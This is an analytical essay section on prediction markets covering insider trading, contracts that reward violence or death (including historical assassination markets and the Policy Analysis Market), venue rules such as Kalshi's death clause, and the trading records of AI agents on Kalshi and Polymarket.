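### Breaking a promise to an employer or the state

Some leaks endanger nobody but still break a promise. Prosecutors say that Michele Spagnuolo, the Google employee, used confidential search rankings to trade 23 contracts and made about $1.2 million. Google was going to publish the rankings anyway, and his trades presumably made the prices more accurate. Macey and Enriques argue that in such a case the trader wrongs the owner of the information, here Google, and not the people on the other side of the bets.

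*Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professors Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk, makes a similar distinction. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, a 21-year-old flew to San Francisco, stood outside the stadium with a stopwatch while singers rehearsed the national anthem, and reportedly made more than $50,000 betting on how long it would last. For the losing bettors, he was as bad to bet against as a singer's assistant with a recording. But he had not promised anyone to keep the information secret, and a rule against his trade would punish the research that these markets are supposed to reward.

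If insider trading is wrong because it breaks a promise to the owner of the information, the owner can remove the wrong by giving permission. Hanson would let each company decide whether insiders may trade its shares, and a company could do the same for contracts on its own sales figures. It might decide that a better forecast is worth the leak. A government planning a raid has no comparable reason to allow it. Permission also doesn't protect other bettors, who would need to know that insiders were allowed to trade.

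### When the insider makes the decision

Tom Rietz, a finance professor and board member of the Iowa Electronic Markets, wants prices to reflect what insiders know. He told Tippie College of Business (2026) that the real problem is "insider control," where an insider can influence the outcome.

Suppose an official can order an operation for Friday or Saturday, and Saturday is slightly safer for the troops. A contract that pays $1 if the operation begins by Friday costs 20 cents. The official can buy 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and then choose Friday, which makes them worth $50,000. The price may rise as the official buys, and it will look like a good forecast once the operation begins, even though the official chose Friday because of the bet.

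Such bets can make earlier prices less accurate too. A $1,000 bet on an outcome priced at 5 cents makes a profit of $19,000, while the same bet at 80 cents makes $250. An official who can choose the outcome therefore earns most by doing what traders least expect. The official also has a reason to keep the decision secret while the shares are cheap. Macey and Enriques describe the same temptation among company managers, who may delay an announcement while they build up a position.

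No official is known to have done this, and the clearest case of a trader who controlled the outcome is minor. The CFTC found that George Santos had traded on his own attendance at the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. He gave up $17,570, paid a $17,500 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban.

Coplan has dismissed fears of insider trading and game-fixing as "outlandish and baseless," according to Benzinga's *Polymarket Founder Says Insider Trading Fears Are 'Outlandish And Baseless'* (2026). He pointed out that a single basketball market might hold only $200,000. But Santos risked his reputation for less than $20,000.

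### Which contracts can tolerate insiders

Macey and Enriques give insider trading a low priority. They would punish people who break a duty of confidence, mostly under existing rules, and leave other well-informed traders alone. They are also fairly relaxed about traders who push prices by buying and selling, because they think this is usually self-defeating. They rely on the older studies in which prices recovered quickly, and they don't address Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that the effects of small pushes can last for months.

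Their main concern is what they call corruption-prone event contracts, whose payout depends on something a trader can materially influence, directly or through other people. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which British law has voided since 1774 instead of waiting for a policyholder to commit murder. They want regulators and exchanges to likewise refuse most contracts on a single pitch, a chief executive's choice of words, a politician's attendance or a power cut. They think little would be lost, because forecasts of these events have so little value. They would keep contracts on national elections, unemployment and hurricanes. They would also keep contracts on interest rates, even though a 12-member committee sets them, because businesses need to insure against rate changes.

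This is a sensible order of priorities, but Macey and Enriques apply it oddly to war. They would ban a contract on a biological attack on Israel but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran, even though a few officials planning a strike could have known about the regime change in advance and helped to cause it. Their test also counts against contracts that strongly tempt people to disclose secrets, so it implies that many contracts on military operations should be banned.

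Insider trading is easiest to defend when the trader obtained the information lawfully or with its owner's permission, cannot change the result and endangers nobody by revealing it early. A pollster betting on a national election meets these conditions, as does an employee forecasting company sales in an internal market, provided the employee can't shift the figures. The Nobel contract is borderline because the leak betrayed the committee but probably did little other damage. Someone who bets on a secret raid they helped plan meets none of the conditions. Outsiders can bet on interest rate decisions without harm, but the rate-setting committee's members and staff should not.

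## Is it wrong to run markets on war and killing?

Some people would object to a contract on a raid even if insiders were kept out, either because it might pay someone to do harm or because they think it is wrong to profit from a killing even if the bet changes nothing. Defenders reply that the prices warn people of violence in time to prepare, but Polymarket's price records support only a weak form of this claim. The moral arguments were written about human bettors, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

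### Two early proposals

Timothy May, who belonged to a movement that hoped encryption would free people from state control, wrote about a market for assassinations in 1994. Jim Bell developed the idea in his 1995–96 essay "Assassination Politics." An organization would publish a list of names, mainly government officials Bell considered guilty of violating other people's rights, and anyone could anonymously add money to the prize for a name. Whoever correctly predicted the date of that person's death would collect the prize. Each prediction would require a payment, to discourage random guesses. Since the killer is best placed to predict the date, the prize works as a bounty, although the organization could claim it was only paying for a forecast.

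The donors in Bell's scheme gave their money away because they wanted someone dead. On an ordinary prediction market, people who bet on a death win money from people who bet on survival, most of whom presumably hope to be right. But someone who wanted the person dead could still enlarge the prize by betting heavily on survival. In 2013 an anonymous programmer opened a site called Assassination Market, with bitcoin bounties on Barack Obama, the US central banker Ben Bernanke and the Swedish politician Beatrice Ask. All three are still alive, and the site appeared to be defunct by 2015.

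The other episode began in 2001, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started funding work on what became the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson helped design it with Net Exchange, a company in San Diego. The project's website, as quoted by Reason, described contracts on the economic, civil and military future of eight Middle Eastern countries and on the effects of US involvement there. Traders would also have been able to bet on combinations of events, such as whether unrest would grow in one country if the United States withdrew its troops from another.

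Registration was due to open on August 1, 2003. Four days earlier, two senators told reporters about sample contracts on the website for betting on whether someone would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the king of Jordan would be overthrown or North Korea would launch a missile attack. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if another country set up betting on the assassination of an American politician. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day.

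In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Hanson (2007) objected that the sample contracts the senators disliked filled less than 2% of two background pictures, and that a colleague had included them as colorful examples. Most of the planned contracts were about the politics of particular countries or the welfare of the United States, so the Policy Analysis Market was not an assassination market. However, its category for special events left room for contracts like the samples. It would also have been a market on war, since military activity was one of its main subjects. Net Exchange later planned a private version without contracts on violence.

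Commercial exchanges sold such contracts anyway. Fan and colleagues note that economists were already studying TradeSports contracts on the removal of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Hanson later defended the kind of market the senators had described. According to *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005), a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, he argued that markets might help predict specific features of attacks, with less anonymity for traders and some prices hidden from the public. He thought they would be far more useful for predicting how changes in security spending would affect the harm done by terrorism.

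### Paying people to cause harm

Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, made the best-known objection on the day of the cancellation. Most traders try to influence their investments, he said in *Trading in Death* (2003), so people who bet on an assassination would try to bring it about. His argument needs four premises:

1. A contract on a violent event pays some traders if the violence happens.
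2. Some of the people who could cause the violence can also buy the contract, and expect to escape punishment.
3. For at least a few of them, the money would make the difference.
4. The resulting harm outweighs the value of the information in the price.

Defenders of these markets often reply that society already accepts similar incentives. Life insurance pays when someone dies, and people have murdered for the money. But governments attach conditions to life insurance. The buyer usually needs a family or financial interest in the insured person's survival, the insurer knows who will receive the money, and courts generally refuse to pay a beneficiary who killed the insured. None of these conditions applies to someone who buys an event contract through an anonymous wallet.

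Shares in weapons manufacturers are a closer comparison, since anyone may buy them and they often rise when war seems likely. But their price also depends on many other things. A forum post, *How much danger should we accept from prediction markets?*, points out that a short seller who spreads false news can't be sure that other market movements won't cancel its effect, whereas a prediction market lets people bet on the event itself. If a strike raises a weapons company's shares by 5%, an investor with $10,000 in them makes $500, while someone who put the same amount into Yes shares on the strike at 20 cents makes $40,000. The stock market can absorb much larger sums, though, so an investor with $10 million could make $500,000 from the shares, and more from options. Event contracts therefore add little temptation for the very rich, but much more for someone with modest savings who can influence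 one event.

### How large is the temptation?

The order book limits what that person can win. Suppose a contract on an attack trades at 5 cents, and other traders offer 2,000 Yes shares at each one-cent step from 5 cents upward. A would-be attacker who thinks the plan has an even chance of success has no reason to pay more than 50 cents a share. Buying every share offered up to that price would cost $25,300 for 92,000 shares. If the attack succeeds, the profit is $66,700, but the expected profit is $20,700 because the plan has an even chance of failing.

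In general, the expected profit is roughly

½ × *D* × (*q* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the starting price, *q* is the chance of the event once the trader has done what they can to cause it, and *D* is the number of shares on offer for each dollar of price (200,000 in the example). The reward grows in proportion to the market's depth but with the square of the trader's influence. Someone who could raise the chance of the attack only from 5% to 15% would expect to make about $1,000. The formula assumes that nobody adds new offers, which a bettor who wanted the attack to happen might do.

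Real war markets have been large enough for traders to make six-figure profits. Common Dreams reports that on February 27, 2026, more than 150 accounts correctly bet that the United States would strike Iran by the next day. At least 16 of them made more than $100,000, and at least 109 more than $10,000. Nobody has shown that any of these traders influenced the strike.

Such sums are small compared with what a government has at stake in a war, and with some official rewards. In August 2025 the United States raised its reward for information leading to Nicolás Maduro's arrest to $50 million, over 100 times the profit that prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke. A member of Maduro's circle willing to betray him for money did not need a prediction market. But $400,000 could matter a great deal to a soldier on the raid, who presumably could not have claimed the reward.

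The sums could matter to terrorists too. Even people who are ready to die for a cause without being paid need money for equipment and travel. Wyden feared that a market would help pay for further attacks. The 9/11 Commission later estimated that the September 11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and a few successful accounts made that much on the Iran strike.

The Mises Institute quotes David Pennock, a researcher who studied betting markets, as saying that a terrorist who bet on his own attack would "reveal his hand," because the bet would push up the price and warn the authorities. In a thin market, an attacker would have to choose between a small bet that earns little and a large one that is conspicuous. The argument is less reassuring in a deep market, because even the suspicious bet on Maduro's removal seems to have had little effect on the price. *Roll the bones* (2003), a post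 on Crooked Timber, pointed out that there are many possible targets. A contract broad enough to attract traders, such as one on any attack in a large country, would not help the police work out where to look.

The incentive is most worrying when one person can cause the harm easily and secretly, as with arson. A contract that pays when a named place burns gives a local bettor a motive to start a fire there, which a general contract on the season's fires does not. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires* cites a retired arson investigator who noticed that some arsonists set fires near casinos they visited. This pattern doesn't show that betting profits cause arson, since a fire near a casino doesn't win anyone a bet there. The share of Oregon's fires caused by humans also rose slightly, from 52% to 56%, but that could have many other causes.

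### Profiting from a death

Many people would object to a bet on a violent death even if they knew the bet could not cause any harm. They argue that such a death is a grave wrong or misfortune for the victim, that nobody should arrange to gain from it, and that someone who buys Yes shares on it is doing so.

*Prediction Markets and The Ethics of Betting on Bad News* (2026), an unsigned essay that draws on the ethicists Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, offers a good reply. Meteorologists earn money by forecasting hurricanes, and epidemiologists by forecasting epidemics. We don't think worse of them for it, because their forecasts help people prepare. The essay argues that a bettor whose forecast is equally useful does nothing worse than they do.

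The comparison leaves out how the two are paid. A meteorologist earns the same salary whether or not the hurricane hits, but someone who holds Yes shares on a strike makes money if it happens and loses money if it doesn't, and so has a financial reason to want it.

In *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* (Boyd, 2026), the philosopher Kenneth Boyd argues that a bettor can have a financial reason to want an event without hoping it happens. Someone may bet on a bad hurricane season because it seems inevitable, and be sorry to win. A bettor may also hope for an event without hoping for everything that follows from it, as a football fan can hope their team wins without wishing misery on the other team's supporters. Boyd concedes that this defense is weak when the event is itself a death, or causes death so directly that nobody could hope for one without the other, as with a nuclear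 attack.

The objection also doesn't apply to everyone who buys Yes. A shop owner near a border might buy shares on an invasion to cover the cost of leaving. The payout would offset part of the owner's loss, but the owner would still much prefer peace. *Roll the bones* argues that such people should buy ordinary insurance instead, because it is cheaper to arrange and covers their actual losses. That is sound advice where insurance is available, but standard property policies usually exclude war damage.

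The essay on bad news adds that winners could donate their profits to the victims. But a bet only moves money from one bettor to another, and the loser could have donated it too. Being able to help the victims is a reason for whoever has the money to give it away, but it doesn't make the bet any better.

### Respect for the victims

Boyd thinks the worry about rooting misses something, because even betting that a named person will survive seems distasteful. He turns to Immanuel Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends. If a bet on whether someone will be killed uses that person's life merely as a way to make money, it is wrong whichever side the bettor takes.

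As it stands, the argument would forbid too much, including bets on basketball games, which also use the players to make money. Boyd answers that bets on death show a callousness that bets on sport do not. But callousness depends on the bettor. An aid worker might trade on a ceasefire because she follows the war closely and thinks the price is wrong, and it is hard to see how she disrespects anyone.

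Consent may explain the difference better than callousness does. Professional athletes choose to compete in public and know that people will bet on them, whereas the residents of Myrnohrad never agreed to have strangers bet on when Russian troops would arrive. Even researchers who use these markets feel uneasy. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), a study of 111 markets about Ukraine, notes that contracts on territory "reduce the fate of real communities to price movements."

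A lack of consent would also explain why people object to some contracts that involve no death and give nobody much reason to cause harm. In September 2026 Polymarket began taking bets on whether any of seven men accused of sexually assaulting or exploiting a Cornell University student would face a felony sex-crime charge. The men deny the allegations. Traders had exchanged more than $450,000 when Polymarket withdrew the contract in October after a public outcry (Cohen, 2026, *Polymarket removes contract allowing wagers on fate of Cornell students*). The company argued that the contract was about whether the government would act, and that this deserves scrutiny. Critics called the contract degrading, and the student who brought the complaint had not agreed to become the subject of a bet.

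Hanson's argument on Overcoming Bias for treating all sources of information alike applies here too, since newspapers also make money from people who never agreed to appear in them. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks that profit alone makes a forecast disrespectful. But we also hold newspapers to standards. Most people accept a report on a murder trial and would be disgusted if a newspaper ran a lottery on the verdict. Respect for victims is therefore a reason against a contract, though not a decisive one, and it is a stronger reason when the price gives the public little information it needs.

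### Betting and public life

The last objection is that if people come to see wars mainly as chances to make money, they may stop asking whether a war is right, and governments will find it easier to fight one. US Senator Chris Murphy, quoted by Boyd, said that once good and evil become a financial product, "I don't know how right and wrong matters any longer." Jordan Liz argues in Common Dreams that these markets may build public support for violence by giving people a financial interest in it.

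The financial part of that claim is weak. Since every Yes share has a matching No share, a market on war creates as much financial interest in peace as in violence. The market could still change attitudes if it attracted people who enjoy violence, or if betting made traders on both sides more callous.

*Prediction Laundering* (2026) describes how Polymarket shows a war as a clean chart, much like a stock price, which may let traders place the moral responsibility on the market instead of on themselves. An AI agent could distance its owner further from that responsibility, because the owner might never learn which events the agent had bet on. This is an inference, since the study was about human users.

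There is little evidence that betting changes anyone's moral views. Santa Clara University's article cites callous comments by people betting on wildfires, but callous people may simply be more likely to make such bets. Traders may also learn a lot about a distant war they would otherwise have ignored. A fair test would randomly give some participants a small stake in a war contract, then compare their attitudes to the war with those of the other participants.

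### How much warning do prices give?

Wyden's statement after the Policy Analysis Market was cancelled, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, called the market "morally questionable" and "dubiously useful." The second criticism is easier to test now because Polymarket has listed thousands of the kind of contract the senators feared.

Fan and colleagues looked at 208 unscheduled events that happened, including strikes, ceasefires and diplomatic meetings. They counted an event as correctly predicted if its most heavily traded contract cost at least 50 cents. One day before the first news report, 193 of the contracts were trading, and 109 of them (56%) met that standard. The contracts on all 51 central bank decisions used for comparison also met it. A week ahead, the figures were 43% for the unscheduled events and 98% for the central bank decisions.

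Prices gave much less warning of violence than of diplomacy. The day before the news, the median price was 97 cents for talks and meetings but only 32 cents for military strikes. Many prices rose in the last few hours, and one minute before the first report, 78% of all the events met the 50-cent standard. Some of that late rise may reflect earlier reports that the researchers' AI agent failed to find.

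These figures don't mean that traders were foolish, since Fan and colleagues looked only at events that happened. Central banks also announce their meeting dates and usually hint at their decisions. But the figures do undermine Polymarket's claim that its prices are 90.4% accurate a month ahead. About 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so someone who always predicted No would be right that often without ever warning of an event.

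Part of the difficulty is that a single price reflects both whether an event will happen and when. Fan and colleagues separate the two by comparing contracts that differ only in their deadlines, a set they call a deadline ladder. One week before the 2026 strike on Iran, the contract for February 28 cost $0.20, the one for March 31 $0.63 and the one for December 31 $0.75. A strike by an early deadline also counts for every later one, so subtracting each price from the next gives the chance of a strike between those two deadlines.

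| Period | Calculation | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| By February 28 | 0.20 | 20% |
| March 1–31 | 0.63 − 0.20 | 43% |
| April 1–December 31 | 0.75 − 0.63 | 12% |
| No strike in 2026 | 1 − 0.75 | 25% |

Traders thought a strike was likely, but they expected it in March. If a strike was coming at all, they gave it a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) of happening by February 28.

People can bet on the date alone by combining contracts. Someone who bought Yes for March 31 at $0.63 and No for February 28 at $0.80 would have paid $1.43. The pair pays $2 if the strike comes in March, a gain of 57 cents, and $1 otherwise, a loss of 43 cents.

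To measure how much prices revealed about each question, Fan and colleagues scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. With only the three Iran deadlines, the score splits like this:

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ (0.20 ÷ 0.75), or about −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9.

The −0.4 is the score for whether a strike would happen and the −1.9 is the score for when, with scores closer to zero being better. The researchers then compared each part with a simple forecast that lacked that information. For timing, the simple forecast kept the same overall chance of a strike but assumed an equal risk on every remaining day. In the Iran example, it would have given about a 3% chance of a strike by February 28. The market's 20% was too low to count as a correct prediction, but it was much more informative than the simple forecast.

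Most ladders did worse. On an average day, prices supplied 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up about one-eighth of the total. The timing estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. Nearly all the timing information came on days when traders already thought the event more likely than not.

The Iran prices also show how a single contract can mislead. On January 14, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached $0.78, but no strike came. The February 28 contract fell from about $0.60 on January 30 to $0.07 on the day before the bombing, so a family in Tehran that relied on it would have felt safest just before the attack.

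Reading the whole ladder gives somewhat more accurate warnings than reading a single contract. When Fan and colleagues used the ladder to predict events within seven days, with a threshold low enough to catch half of them, 26.5% of the warnings were right, compared with 21.1% for a single contract. Only 3.9% of the days in the study were followed by such an event, so a warning meant the risk was about seven times the usual level. An aid agency might reasonably delay a convoy on that basis, but a city could not evacuate at every warning. The study doesn't compare prices with the forecasts of intelligence analysts or careful newspaper readers, so it can't show how much the market adds to what they already know.

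Contracts with the nearest deadlines are the most tempting to officials who could move an operation by a day and to insiders who know its date. Fan and colleagues found that bettors won and lost more money over when events would happen ($836 million) than over whether they would ($662 million), even though prices revealed little about dates. A venue could drop contracts that expire within days and keep those with deadlines months away. It would lose some near-term warnings but keep most of the information, and it would remove much of the reward for changing or leaking a date.

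### Contracts that turn on a death

Venues have mostly tried something narrower, a rule about deaths. The main test so far is Kalshi's contract on Ali Khamenei, which settled at the last price before his death instead of at $1. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote, "We don't list markets directly tied to death," according to 404 Media's *With Iran War Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy*.

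Prediction Desk's *Kalshi faces Iran market backlash* reports that bettors had traded nearly $55 million on the contract, and that the price of Yes was 68 cents and rising, when Iranian state media confirmed that Khamenei was dead. Kalshi put the cutoff at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time, but news reports described the cutoff differently. Finance Magnates' *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* refers to the last price before the news broke, and DL News refers to the last price before official confirmation. The difference matters because the price was moving quickly and traders could not know the time of death themselves.

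The rule changes what a Yes share is worth. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of leaving office alive, a 40% chance of being killed and a 50% chance of staying. A trader who thinks that death counts as leaving office would pay up to 50 cents for a share. Under Kalshi's rule, a trader gets back roughly the current price if the leader dies. The fair price is then the chance of leaving office alive divided by the chance of not dying, 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17 cents. A price of 68 cents would have made sense only if traders thought Khamenei was very likely to resign, flee or be deposed. Many of them probably either hadn't read the rule or expected to sell to people who hadn't.

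Mansour apologized and promised that no user would lose a dollar. Traders still filed a $54 million class action, which Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* describes. They accuse Kalshi of using the clause to avoid paying. But in a matched market, a lower payment to holders of Yes normally means a higher payment to holders of No. The stronger complaint is that the market's title was about whether Khamenei would be "out", yet the most likely way for him to leave office paid nothing extra.

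The rule removes most of the reward for a killing. Someone who bought 10,000 Yes shares at 30 cents and saw the price reach 40 cents before the death would make $1,000 instead of $7,000. But a person who knew about the attack could still profit if other traders bid up the price beforehand. The rule also doesn't address the objection that betting on a leader's fate during a bombing campaign is disrespectful in itself.

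Polymarket has relied more on withdrawing contracts after complaints. Common Dreams reports that Polymarket took more than $800,000 in bets on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated by certain dates, then removed the market after a backlash, though Boyd attributes the contract to Kalshi. Several bills in Congress would ban contracts on war or death.

A rule about a named person's death also doesn't cover most of the killing in a war. InGame describes the $553,000 that "Magamyman" made around the strike on Iran as a profit on Khamenei's death. A contract on the strike could pay the full $1 for the operation that killed him, because its wording didn't mention a death. To stop people from profiting from killings, venues would have to remove contracts on military strikes too. Judging by the prices, the public would lose little warning of the day an attack begins, but it would lose a better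 guide to whether one is likely in the coming months.

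## How good are AI agents at trading these markets?

An AI agent that trades well can build up a large stake and use it to move prices, while a bad trader mostly loses its owner's money. By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters. But good forecasts don't guarantee profits, and in the most thorough public test of trading, all six AI agents lost money on Kalshi. Unlike most of the evidence on manipulation and insider trading, these results come from tests of AI systems, but hardly any of the tests involved sensitive events.

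### Matching people and beating prices

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). People had taken the top two places in the previous Cup (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Luck probably affected the exact order. An August 20 leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows an AI system in first place but people in second and third.

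Metaculus also pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best "bots," its name for AI entrants built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Only the best systems, then, roughly match experts, and an ordinary customer's agent may be much worse.

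The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. ForecastBench is an ongoing test of forecasts on real questions, and superforecasters are people with an outstanding forecasting record.

To make money, however, an agent has to know something the price doesn't already reflect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with prediction market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due. None was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

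ForecastBench had shown entrants a market price ten days older than the one it compared their forecasts with, so the comparison was slightly harder than beating the price they saw. But a trader also has to beat the current price. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than someone who copied the older price.

ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without that older price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The comparison understates what the best current systems can do, because these models lack the research tools of the top entries and many of the 527 entries are old. Still, the results show that a model can look like a good forecaster by repeating the market price, even though a trader makes no money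 by doing so.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices, its positions and recent results. It could search the web, write notes for later and place orders without human approval, within fixed limits on position size. All six chose from the same 29 series of markets. From February 9 they also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole site for markets.

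| Model | Kalshi, first 34 days | Kalshi, all 57 days | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −4.4% | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% |
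| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | no trades |

The average loss on Kalshi was about 24%. Neither the number of searches a model ran nor the amount of text it processed was related to its returns. Models whose first bet on a market was right more often tended to do better.

Weather markets accounted for 71% to 97% of the agents' settled Kalshi positions, depending on the model, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the test was largely a weather-forecasting benchmark. Specialist traders with good weather models presumably took much of the agents' money.

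The average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%, or 1.4% excluding the model that never traded. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their own account values imply that the Kalshi accounts fell by about 12% between February 14 and March 9. The agents made 481 trades on Polymarket, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi over the full eight weeks. An agent that keeps most of its money in cash can't lose much, so the smaller losses are weak evidence that the agents were better at choosing markets for themselves.

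AI companies have since replaced all six models with stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues tried four newer models in March, but only for three days and with simulated money, which is far too little to judge them by. The losses show that frontier models in early 2026 could not trade profitably with simple tools, but not how well the models of December 2026 can trade.

### How an accurate forecaster loses money

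Trading costs explain part of the agents' losses. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. An agent that buys a share at 50 cents and can sell it for only 48 has lost 4% before any fees. Doing this seven times with its whole account would lose it about a quarter of its money, even without a bad forecast. The six agents closed 51% to 83% of their positions before settlement, so they often paid this cost, but their losses came mainly from bad weather forecasts.

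An agent can also be right often and still lose money if it pays too much. A trader who buys favorites at 90 cents and wins 85% of the time loses an average of 5 cents a share. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and almost broke even. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training made an agent's predictions more accurate but its returns worse, with the most accurate version losing 14.8%.

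An agent's profit depends on the size of its bets as well as the accuracy of its forecasts. Suppose ten contracts cost 50 cents each. An agent correctly gives one of them an 80% chance, but gives each of the other nine 55% when the true chance is 45%. Measured by squared error, its ten forecasts are closer to the truth than the prices are. If it buys 100 Yes shares of each contract, on average it makes $30 on the first and loses $5 on each of the others, for a net loss of $15. If it instead buys 10 shares for every percentage point by which its forecast exceeds the price, it buys 300 shares of the first contract and 50 of each of the others. On average, it then makes $90 on the first and loses a total of $22.50 on the others, for a net gain of $67.50.

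Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove a general version of this result. Let *q* be the price, *p* the forecast and *r* the true chance. Someone who buys *p* − *q* Yes shares (or *q* − *p* No shares if the forecast is below the price) has an expected profit before trading costs of

(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *q*) = ½ [(*r* − *q*)² − (*r* − *p*)² + (*p* − *q*)²].

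The first two terms in the brackets measure how much closer the forecast is to the truth than the price is. If that difference is positive, so is the expected profit, because the last term can't be negative. The same is true of the totals over many contracts, which is why the second way of betting worked in the example.

The last term also means that an agent can make money with bad forecasts, so a profitable record doesn't prove that its forecasts are accurate. If a Yes share costs 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent estimates 90%, the agent's error is three times the market's. It still makes an average of 10 cents on every Yes share it buys.

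Standard betting rules can lose money even when the bettor's forecast is more accurate than the market's prices. The best known, the Kelly criterion, makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run if the forecast is exactly right. Gu and colleagues describe a contest with three possible winners, priced at 80, 10 and 10 cents. The agent's forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The prices and the forecast are both badly wrong, though the forecast is slightly closer. With $1,000, an agent following the rule would bet $640 on the first outcome, $320 on the second and $40 on the third. The expected payout is $720, an expected loss of $280.

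Wang and colleagues took the forecasts and prices from 59 archived decisions by their trading agent, Raven-Agent, and varied only which bets to place and how much to stake. Betting $10 on each of 58 contracts lost 10.7%. Spreading the same total in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. The agent's risk rules removed the most doubtful bets, leaving 42, and betting $10 on each of those lost 4.7%. On the same 42 bets, stakes based on a quarter of what the Kelly criterion recommends made 15.9%, or $131 on $820.

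The 55.5% loss is consistent with Gu and colleagues' guarantee, which requires forecasts that are better than the market price. Raven-Agent's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Betting more where it disagreed most with the market therefore meant betting more on its worst mistakes. The 15.9% gain is weak evidence that the agent's own rules work, since a few large winners among 42 bets could account for it. But the spread from −55.5% to +15.9% shows that a forecasting score is a poor guide to an agent's profits.

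### Later tests and founders' stories

Gu and colleagues also tried their method with real money. An agent using Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days with $200 and made 80.33%, or about $161. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. This is the most encouraging live result from researchers so far, but a $200 account can fill its orders in markets where a $200,000 account would move the price against itself. One member of the team also works for Kalshi's research arm.

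*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), which tested six agents on stocks, gives a reason for caution about newer models. It found that the agents' returns came from being invested in the stock market, not from skill at picking stocks. They traded on the right kind of news, but too late to profit from it, and they earned just as much without any headlines. A year of trading was not enough to tell most of the models apart, so a few good months are weak evidence of an agent's skill. Grok 4.20's early gains on Kalshi also did not last. It was up 15.5% on February 6 after 17 good days in a row, lost 9% in just over five hours on February 11 when several related bets failed together, and finished down 20%.

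The evidence for much larger profits is anecdotal. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believed it. Nobody else has good reason to rely on such a claim. If prices were fair, a trader who started with $35 and kept betting until they had $2 million or nothing would reach $2 million about once in 57,000 attempts. When enough people try, somebody will succeed by luck, and that person is more likely than the others to found a company and talk about it. To check the claim, an outsider would need the full trading record, including any accounts in which the founder lost everything.

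### Programs already in the market

The programs with the clearest record of profit use arbitrage, which exploits prices that don't add up and requires no forecasting. A bot can buy a Yes and a No share together for less than $1, or buy a Yes share in every candidate when the whole set costs less than $1 and exactly one of them must win. Saguillo and co-authors, in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket. Bots are well suited to these trades because the opportunities are brief and the rule is simple. But the total covers everyone who made such trades, so it doesn't measure the skill of AI agents.

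Ordinary customers can now get agents too. The brokerage Public, for example, linked up with Kalshi in September 2026. Experience with cryptocurrency suggests that many people will hand money to an agent if offered one. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), written by the laboratory that ran the service, describes 3,505 agents that users funded with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. Each traded a set of 12 tokens for 21 days, and together they called the language model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes per agent.

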